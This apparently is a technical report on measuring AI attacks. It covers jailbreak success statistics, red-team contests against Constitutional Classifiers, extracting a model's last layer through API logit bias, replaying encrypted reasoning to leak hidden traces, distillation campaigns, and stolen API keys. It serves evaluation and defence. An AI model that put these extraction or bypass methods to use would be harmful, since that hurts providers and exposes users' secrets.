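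This holds for a single task with a fixed p. Testers usually know only the average over many tasks, and putting that into the formula can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose an attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, and the share of tasks broken after 100 attempts on each is also 1%. If the attack instead succeeds 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is the same but the share is 43%. For independent attempts, the formula is accurate only if every task is equally hard. Otherwise it overestimates the share, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks that are already broken or never will be. An attacker who learns from each failure can still succeed more often than the formula predicts.

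One of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments provides a rough check of the formula. With Vicuna, one of the three models, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests when the model gave one answer to each, and on 66% when it gave five. The formula gives 85% for five answers. A shortfall would be expected if some requests are much harder than others, though the researchers ran each version only once.

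Repeating a request can also work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, in their original wording. With one answer per request, the language model judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at a common default setting for randomness, it counted at least one success on 50% of the requests. A rough reading by hand gave 42%. Keyword matching gave 100%, partly because it counted some incoherent answers as successes. Newer models may behave differently, but a single refusal from any model that samples its answers is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request again.

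*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made such curves a subject of study. The attack makes random character-level changes to a harmful request and samples answers until one gets through. The results roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(attack success rate) = a·N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. With b = 0.5, for example, an attack that breaks 10% of requests within 10 attempts would break about 79% within 1,000, compared with more than 99.9% under the formula for equally hard requests. The researchers used the power law to forecast success from a tenth as many samples, but they acknowledged that their judge's false positives made the fit less certain.

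Forecasts from such curves need some caution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that averaging unequal success rates is known to produce curves of roughly this shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that the original attempts were not strictly independent, since the software drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 tries.

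A tester who stores every answer can calculate much of the curve directly. If s of M stored answers to a request are successes, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. With two successes among 100 answers, ten attempts would include one about 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. A hundred copies of the same answer amount to one attempt, so the paper recommends reporting the number of distinct answers divided by the number of attempts.

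### The rule of three

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a success, the upper bound is about 1%. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

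With no successes in 50 single answers, the attack success rate for Llama 2 could still have been as high as about 6% per answer. That test was too small to rule out the successes that appeared with 100 answers per request, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The bound also assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a new kind of prompt. If the 300 trials were ten prompts repeated 30 times each, the sample size for judging new prompts is only ten, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that work is about 26%.

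The training method in *RAISED* cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model. The paper limits its claims to static attacks because its adaptive search mostly stalled at a score of zero. Running that search another thousand times would have lowered the rule-of-three upper bound on the success rate without showing how the model would fare against a search that works.

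### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automatic judge makes two kinds of error. It counts some failed attacks as successes (false positives) and misses some real successes. If the real success rate is r, the judge's true positive rate is T and its false positive rate is F, the judge will report

observed rate = T·r + F·(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

Suppose a judge marks 5% of attack attempts as successful, and hand-labelled answers show that it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. The real success rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In 10,000 attempts, about 230 would succeed. The judge would flag 207 of those and 293 failures, so most of the successes it counted would be false.

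The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of F. If the tester estimated F at 3% from six mistakes on 200 hand-labelled failures, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the corrected rate anywhere from zero to more than 4%. F also varies between attacks. A keyword judge that works tolerably on direct requests fails completely on translated ones, so the same correction won't work for both.

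False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of tasks as broken after 50 attempts at each, if its errors were independent. A tester who reports success within 50 attempts should therefore check the answers that the judge counted as successes.

### Blocked attacks and blocked customers

The bank could lower its attack success rate by putting a filter in front of the assistant. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter detects 95% of attacks but also blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests (its false positive rate).

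| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. That may be acceptable if a blocked customer just has to rephrase the question, but if an alarm freezes the account, the bank locks out about ten customers for each attacker it stops. A stricter setting might catch 99 attacks with a 1% false positive rate, but it would block about 9,000 more legitimate requests to stop four more attacks. That could be worthwhile to prevent fraudulent payments, but hardly to prevent rude answers. The 95% catch rate also applies to each attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting one past the filter within 14 tries.

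Ordinary traffic can hide another cost. In tests reported in *RAISED*, a filter called PromptGuard 2 left Gemma-4-12B's performance on AgentDojo unchanged when nobody was attacking, at 84.5% of tasks. Under attack, the filter cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. (This count includes tasks in which the attacker succeeded too.)

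### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published several rounds of tests of Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users send and what Claude writes. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

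*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six.

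The prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The result showed that strong resistance to skilled attackers was possible at that refusal rate, but it did not rule out a universal jailbreak. One report had seemed to contain one, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm, and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could have used the fault.

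The best-known figures come from a later system with a lower refusal rate. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million.

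The 86% depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human contest, an earlier version of Claude without classifiers had an attack success rate of only about 14%, largely because participants had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. The drop to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers stop attacks of the kinds in the test set, including some left out of training. But the test was static, with prompts fixed in advance.

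Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, apparently only those who got past the first question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses during the week.

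This result is compatible with the earlier contest. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is about a 58% chance that nobody in a group of 183 can. The comparison is rough because the systems, questions and prizes differed, but it suggests that finding no universal jailbreak in the earlier contest was weak evidence that none existed.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported on the successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first retested a version of the original design and found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. Some attacks had worked by disguising the answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The new classifiers therefore read both together. To save computing, a lightweight check on Claude's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

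Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system, but no universal jailbreak, in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. The system flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on a month of real traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 2025 rate of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% refused by the version that Cunningham and colleagues retested, which was the one used in the security comparison.

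The new system is probably harder to break, but the counts are small. At the rate found in the retest, 198,000 attempts on the old design would have produced no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time, even if the attempts had been independent. They weren't, because each attacker made many related attempts. Another reason for caution is that participants in the prize programme also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

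### Facts to report with the rate

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need in order to check an attack success rate. One is a baseline in which the tester sends the unaltered requests as many times as the attack does, because some successes may come from repetition alone. The table applies most of their list to the bank's assistant, with invented figures, and adds the burden on customers. Whether these results should delay a launch is a separate decision.

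| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Exact model version, instructions and sampling settings, with production filters on |
| Definition of success | The assistant reveals another customer's data |
| Choice of tasks | 40 tasks based on the bank's fraud records |
| Attacker's access | Outputs only, plus a description of the filter |
| Attack and budget | A language model rewrites each prompt after seeing the reply; ten attempts per task, with no early stopping |
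| Result and unit | 12 of 40 tasks (30%); 31 of 400 attempts (7.75%) |
| Baseline | Unaltered requests, ten times each: 1 of 40 tasks |
| Judge | Language model, with error rates from hand-labelled answers; staff checked all 31 successes |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 17% to 47% for tasks; a second complete run broke 10 of 40 |
| Cost to customers | The filter blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests |

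## Copying a model through its API

A customer can harm a provider without any jailbreak or prompt injection, by sending ordinary-looking requests and using the replies to copy the model. Some attackers recover numbers inside the model, such as its weights. Others ignore the weights and train a second model to behave like the first, which is the more common kind of copying. (Recovering the text that a model learned from is a separate privacy problem.)

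### Finding a model's hidden width

An attacker can use a model's outputs to work out its weights. Suppose a small classifier multiplies d features by d weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. The attacker can convert the probability back to the total, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. After d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them.

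A large language model combines billions of weights in far more complicated ways, but its last step is linear. The model condenses the text so far into a list h of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token:

z = Wh

V is usually much larger than d, so the scores can't vary independently. If d = 2 and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in W, their scores are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so every list of scores lies on one plane. An attacker can find that plane without seeing W.

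With a real model, the attacker sends n different prompts and places the n lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. If the columns of H are the corresponding hidden lists, then

Z = WH

The rank of Z is the largest number of its columns you can pick without any of them being a combination of the others. Every column of Z is a combination of the d columns of W, so the rank can't exceed d. With enough varied prompts, it normally reaches d. The attacker adds prompts until the rank stops rising, and that final rank is the hidden width.

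APIs usually return log probabilities, which differ from the scores by the same amount for every token in a list, so the attacker subtracts one token's value from all the others to remove this offset. APIs also round their outputs, and the rounding errors increase the rank of Z with every prompt. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of Z, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop after the d-th.

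The same calculation recovers W itself, up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. The scores can't determine G because WG⁻¹ and GH multiply to give the same scores as W and H.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's API returned only the few highest log probabilities, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used the bias to push other tokens into that group, then subtracted it from the results.

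OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their APIs in response. The cheap version of the attack stops working if customers can't combine the logit bias with the returned probabilities. A provider can run the rank test on its own API and compare the result with the model's true width. Even in 2024 the damage was limited, since the last layer and the width are far from a working copy.

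### What a copier learns from answers, grades and reasoning

Someone who wants a model's abilities can do without its weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If y is the teacher's reply to a prompt x, and q is the probability that the student gives to each next token, training adjusts the student to lower

−[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

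The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text. If the API returned the teacher's probability for every token, the copier could train the student to match those too, and the student would learn more from each reply. Hiding scores therefore hinders both kinds of copying, but distillation still works with text alone.

Developers use distillation all the time. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that they use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. Adversarial distillation means training on another model's outputs without its developer's permission. (CNAS reserves the term for copying on behalf of foreign adversaries, so it would leave out an American start-up that did the same thing.)

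The simplest material to collect is answers. They show the student where the teacher ended up, but little of how it got there.

A copier can also use the teacher to grade answers. The copier's own model, the student, writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which it can't get from the teacher's answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes copiers who also ask the teacher to explain its grading in full, including its criteria and how it finds errors.

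Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes before it answers. Ordinary training on them teaches a student model to break a problem down as the teacher did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore show customers at most a summary, but this protection is incomplete. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) introduces "trace inversion" models, which write a plausible chain of reasoning from the question, the answer and any summary. Students trained on these synthetic traces did better than students trained on other models' answers and summaries.

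*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment of this kind by Zhang and colleagues, which used GPT-5.4 mini's replies to 10,000 prompts. A small open-weight student model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on the answers alone, and 76.0% after training on reconstructed reasoning. This substantial gain came from text that GPT-5.4 mini never wrote, and from far fewer prompts than were used in the campaigns that providers have since described.

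### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in breach of its terms. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and asked it to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished replies.

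DeepSeek's exchanges made up less than 1% of the total, but there were 15 times as many of them as there were prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and they were aimed at grades and reasoning. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a copier gained.

The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy software developer, so a limit on each account would have caught little of this. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at the same narrow skill. The laboratories bought access from proxy services that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

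Showing that accounts act together is easier than showing who controls them. The table lists signals that Anthropic described, along with other explanations, innocent or not, that an investigator would have to rule out.

| Signal | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic (DeepSeek) | One operator controls the accounts | A reseller serves many unrelated customers |
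| Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles (Moonshot) | The company's staff sent the requests | Staff acted on their own, or someone copied their details |
| Timing that fitted the company's public product plans (MiniMax) | The replies were for a coming model | Coincidence, if the plans were vague |
| Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours (MiniMax) | The operator wanted the newest abilities | Many ordinary customers switch quickly |

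The alternatives become less plausible when several signals are consistent, and Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It claims "high confidence" in all three attributions. But it published only the types of evidence, not the records, so outsiders can judge only whether its reasoning would be sound if the records are as described. Some support comes from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models, according to Just Security.

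### Encrypted reasoning that worked in the wrong places

A model needs its reasoning trace again on the next turn of the conversation, even when the provider hides that trace from the customer. To avoid storing the trace, providers encrypted it and gave it to the customer's software, which sent it back with each new request.

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that a provider's servers would accept an encrypted block in a new conversation, from a different customer and, in many cases, for a different model. An attacker could therefore give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker model to write it out, without breaking the encryption or triggering the strong model's safeguards. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though not for every pair of models. At ordinary prices, decoding 10,000 long reasoning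 traces would have cost about $720.

The researchers had no actual reasoning traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens billed. The two matched closely for most of the 120 programming problems they checked. A model that invented its own version of the reasoning would be unlikely to match so often, but matching lengths can't confirm every word.

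The team also decoded encrypted blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that users had posted online, and 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item, including working passwords and API keys. Some users had removed secrets from the visible text without knowing that the encrypted blocks repeated them.

Another researcher, Green, had told the providers in May that the blocks were interchangeable. According to Green, they did not acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues reported the full attack before publishing it. All the providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could not repeat the attacks.

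The paper proposes two main fixes. A provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier, though this requires more storage and makes the API more complicated. Or it can tie each encrypted block to one account, one conversation and the exact text that came before, so that the servers reject it anywhere else.

People were already using a similar method to copy models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity across more than 15,000 users. That is about four requests per user at the peak, so the campaign would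 have been very hard to find by looking at accounts one at a time. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. It also stopped people from replaying other users' encrypted reasoning.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many users had links to Moonshot or how often the requests succeeded. The 16,000 requests were therefore attempts, and the number of traces stolen was not reported.

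According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the August repairs also left a gap in a feature that compresses long conversations, and OpenAI did not close it until 23 October.

### OpenAI's extraction test

A provider testing these protections has the true reasoning, so it can compare recovered text with the original. It also has to let the attacker adapt, for the same reasons as in prompt injection tests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports an internal test of automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from the company's models. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the attackers had black-box access and that the results combine attacks by six models.

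The last column below shows the estimated number of attempts needed to collect 10,000 traces. The estimate assumes that the success rates are per attempt and that each success yields one complete trace.

| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts for 10,000 traces, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500; 5 million |
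| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 43,700; 1.1 million |

A 0.2% success rate would be worrying for a jailbreak that does harm the first time it works, but a copier needs thousands of successes, so the average rate matters more here. The copier will also choose the easier target, which was the earlier request before the changes and is now the current one. Collecting 10,000 traces therefore takes about 60 times as many requests as before, not the 270 times calculated from the first row alone. At 8,000 requests a day, the pace of the July peak, collecting them would take about 139 days, up from a little over two.

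This may be a best case. An average over six attackers may hide one that does much better, and a real copier would use that one. Someone who found a wording that worked reliably could also repeat it, and then most later attempts would succeed. The comparison changes the model and the safeguards together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

The new safeguards closely follow the researchers' advice. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 ties its reasoning to the history of the conversation, and that older models with weaker protection can no longer read that reasoning. This slightly inconveniences honest developers, because if their software edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed.

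Success rates also don't measure how soon the provider would notice the copying. To measure that, the provider could have its own staff run a copying campaign from accounts that the detection team doesn't know about, and count the traces they collect before someone bans the accounts.

### How much exact reasoning helps a student

Preventing extraction matters more if exact reasoning traces teach a student model much that the text visible to customers doesn't. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of one pretrained model on the same teacher's outputs from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what a customer would see: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use.

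After this first stage, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Both students then had a further round of reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario, the exact-trace student did better after that round only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets".

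OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit how much offensive cyber skill a copier can transfer. The result supports this for a copier with a lot of computing power, but less strongly than the extraction figures might suggest. Both students learned from the teacher, so the study measures only what exact traces add. Measuring the full effect of distillation would require a third student trained without the teacher's output. A skilled copier might also use trace inversion to recover some of the missing reasoning, which would narrow the gap between the two students.

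### Anthropic's figures and the customers they leave out

In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* also reports a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens extracted, which is the same range. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

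OpenAI staged attacks and counted the ones that worked, whereas Anthropic estimated what real copiers obtained. Anthropic's measurement is closer to what matters but harder to make, because a company can count only the harvesting it detects. If the safeguards led copiers to disguise their requests better, some of the apparent drop would be harvesting that Anthropic no longer detected. Both results are internal, and neither company has an incentive to look hard for reasons to revise its own figure downwards.

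A fall in copying at one company may not mean a fall overall, because some copiers may have moved to another company's models. IBTimes UK cites a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI.

The percentage should also come with a false-positive rate, since a provider could stop all distillation by refusing everyone. As with the bank's filter, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes could ban many legitimate accounts, because copiers are a small minority of customers.

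The people most at risk are probably those whose work resembles copying, such as researchers who send thousands of near-identical prompts to run a benchmark, companies that use one model to grade another's answers, and teachers who ask for every step of a solution. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which it calls the routes fraudsters most often exploit, so honest applicants in those groups have more to prove.

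### What the accused say

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. China's Fudan University (2026) argued in May that American laboratories were presenting a widely accepted technique as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security.

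Distillation has American defenders too. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. He was arguing about what the rules should be, which leaves the complaint about fraudulent accounts unanswered.

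Critics also object that the companies complaining about copying built their own models on other people's work. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Providers argue that training on published text is fair use, and they can reply that copying their models is a separate matter of contract, because customers agreed not to build competing models from the output. The critics have a reasonable point about consistency, but it doesn't change whether the campaigns took place or address the worry that a copy may keep a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

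On the facts, the evidence gets thinner at each step. There is little reason to doubt that many coordinated accounts tried to extract reasoning, and independent researchers confirmed that the method worked. The link to particular companies rests on records that only the providers hold. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. (Providers have some reason for keeping such records private, since publishing them would show copiers what to change.)

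Establishing whether the copied text was then used to train a released model is even harder. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3 off with a few words of Claude's reasoning, it continued in Claude's style and sometimes gave almost the same answer. The Indian Express reports that DeepSeek's model and an American one did not do this, which makes K3 look unusual. But K3 might have picked up the style from Claude's writing on the internet, and the researchers say the comparison "cannot causally establish distillation".

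### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, sided with the providers. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It describes shared premium subscriptions, a grey market of proxies, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

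The agencies' dates are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list. It updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so it could have used some of the spring releases for the later versions, but that doesn't explain how it could have copied GPT-5 by the middle of the year.

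The most likely explanation is an editing error, such as a wrong end date or a list that merged records from several periods. The agencies may well have good evidence that the campaigns happened. But the advisory isn't a reliable guide to which models were trained on which other models' output, which is most of what it adds to the companies' own accounts. Another odd entry, listed under Moonshot, is OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download.

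The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which they infer from its scale and sophistication. But the amount of copied data can't establish how much it helped. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny fraction of the text. They could still matter a great deal, because a small amount of good reasoning late in training can improve a model sharply. Settling the question would require comparing the same model trained with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do.

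Much of the agencies' practical advice is sensible, such as watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and sharing warnings between companies. Their recommendation that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, to make the text less useful as training data, is riskier.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher model selects words, so that its reasoning still reaches the right answer but is poor training material for a student model. In an example from a talk on the method, the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%, with the teacher at 80%. The reasoning traces looked mostly normal, with occasional nonsense such as computer code in a school mathematics problem. A copier could filter out such passages, and the agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A test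 that trains the student on unfiltered traces would therefore overstate the protection.

A legitimate customer flagged by mistake has no such checks, so they may keep using subtly altered answers. If they were banned instead, they would know something was wrong and could appeal.

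## Stolen keys, runaway costs and leaked data

The resellers that copiers use also sell cheap access to ordinary developers, sometimes using stolen API keys. Each key's owner pays for whatever the reseller's customers do with it. An attacker without a key can still run up costs by making a model do far more work than a request needs, or use the service to get other people's data.

### How a stolen key becomes a bill

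An API key is a string that a program sends with each request. The server treats whoever sends it as the owner, usually without a second check such as a code sent to a phone. Developers leave keys in shared code and on web pages. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that 1,748 working keys to 14 services were exposed on the web. Services that store keys for their customers can lose them too. According to 一色, in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている*, the company behind the coding agent OpenCode said in October 2026 that an intruder might have taken keys stored in its Console service, affecting 1.4% of the service's users.

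Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this kind of theft "token jacking". (The "token" here is the key, not the pieces of text that providers bill for.) It typically works like this:

1. A thief copies a key, or takes over a developer's account and creates new ones. With a privileged account, the thief can also remove billing limits and turn off alerts.
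2. A reseller, known as a transfer station, adds the key to a pool behind proxy software, which switches between keys and hides them from buyers.
3. Developers buy the reseller's credits at a discount, often on Chinese-language marketplaces.
4. The provider bills the key's owner at the end of the billing period, which may be the first the owner hears of it.

The discounts can be very large. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a reseller that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a model that cost $1.12 from its developer. Google's investigators think another reseller, Jet Night, could only profit by using stolen keys, because it charged about $60 a month for access that normally costs $100 to $250. The low price alone doesn't prove this, since a reseller can also save money by secretly sending requests to a worse model,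 as Unit 42 warns buyers. But the investigators also found someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that this supplier made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly a million dollars, or about $2 a call.

Unit 42 has also seen nearly a million dollars in charges, and Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* mentions a loss of the same size and one of $25,000 for a single software architect. Some of these reports may describe the same incident. Security companies also tend to hear about the worst cases, and they sell protection against them, so a million dollars is probably far from typical.

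### How soon someone uses an exposed key

Researchers measure how quickly leaked keys are found by leaking working ones on purpose. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the security company Entro posted keys to Amazon's cloud service on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Someone tried them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. Cabra doesn't say how many keys Entro leaked, so the average may rest on only a few. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test that put live keys in 75 private code repositories and then made the repositories public. It reports that the keys went undiscovered for six minutes.

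How quickly attackers use a leaked key depends on where it appears. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes an older test in which attackers used keys from GitHub within minutes, keys from Pastebin within hours, and keys from Stack Overflow and Reddit after one to five days.

When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys to GitHub, the first attempts to use them came within minutes, but nearly all of them were from one company. Not everyone who tries a leaked key is a thief, so these studies measure how soon anyone uses a key, which may be well before a criminal does. The owner still has to act before finding out who used the key, and a nightly scan for leaked keys would be too slow in either case.

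Entro's intruders gathered information before trying to run a model. One checked how much the account was spending, and another made nine requests to see which models were available. The bank's partners would seldom have a reason to do either, so an alert on such requests could warn the bank before an intruder runs up a bill.

### What a cap, a limit and an alert each change

Suppose the bank charges partners $20 per million output tokens and allows each key two million tokens a minute. A thief who uses one partner's key at that limit runs up $40 in charges a minute, or 40 × 1,440 = $57,600 a day. The bank and the partner must then settle who pays. The thief's requests also take up capacity on the bank's servers, so customers may get slower answers.

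The table shows the effect three controls would have over the first 24 hours, excluding the partner's own spending. The spending cap stops the key at $500 a day. The token limit allows 50,000 output tokens a minute, which cost $1. Staff get an alert once spending on the key reaches $200.

| Controls | Loss in 24 hours | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | $57,600 | Service continues |
| Spending cap | $500 | Loses service after 12.5 minutes |
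| Token limit | $1,440 | Competes with the thief for the allowance |
| Alert, with the key revoked 30 minutes later | $1,400 | Needs a new key after 35 minutes |
| Alert, with the key revoked 8 hours later | $19,400 | Needs a new key the next morning |
| All three, with the key revoked 30 minutes after the alert | $230 | Needs a new key after 230 minutes |

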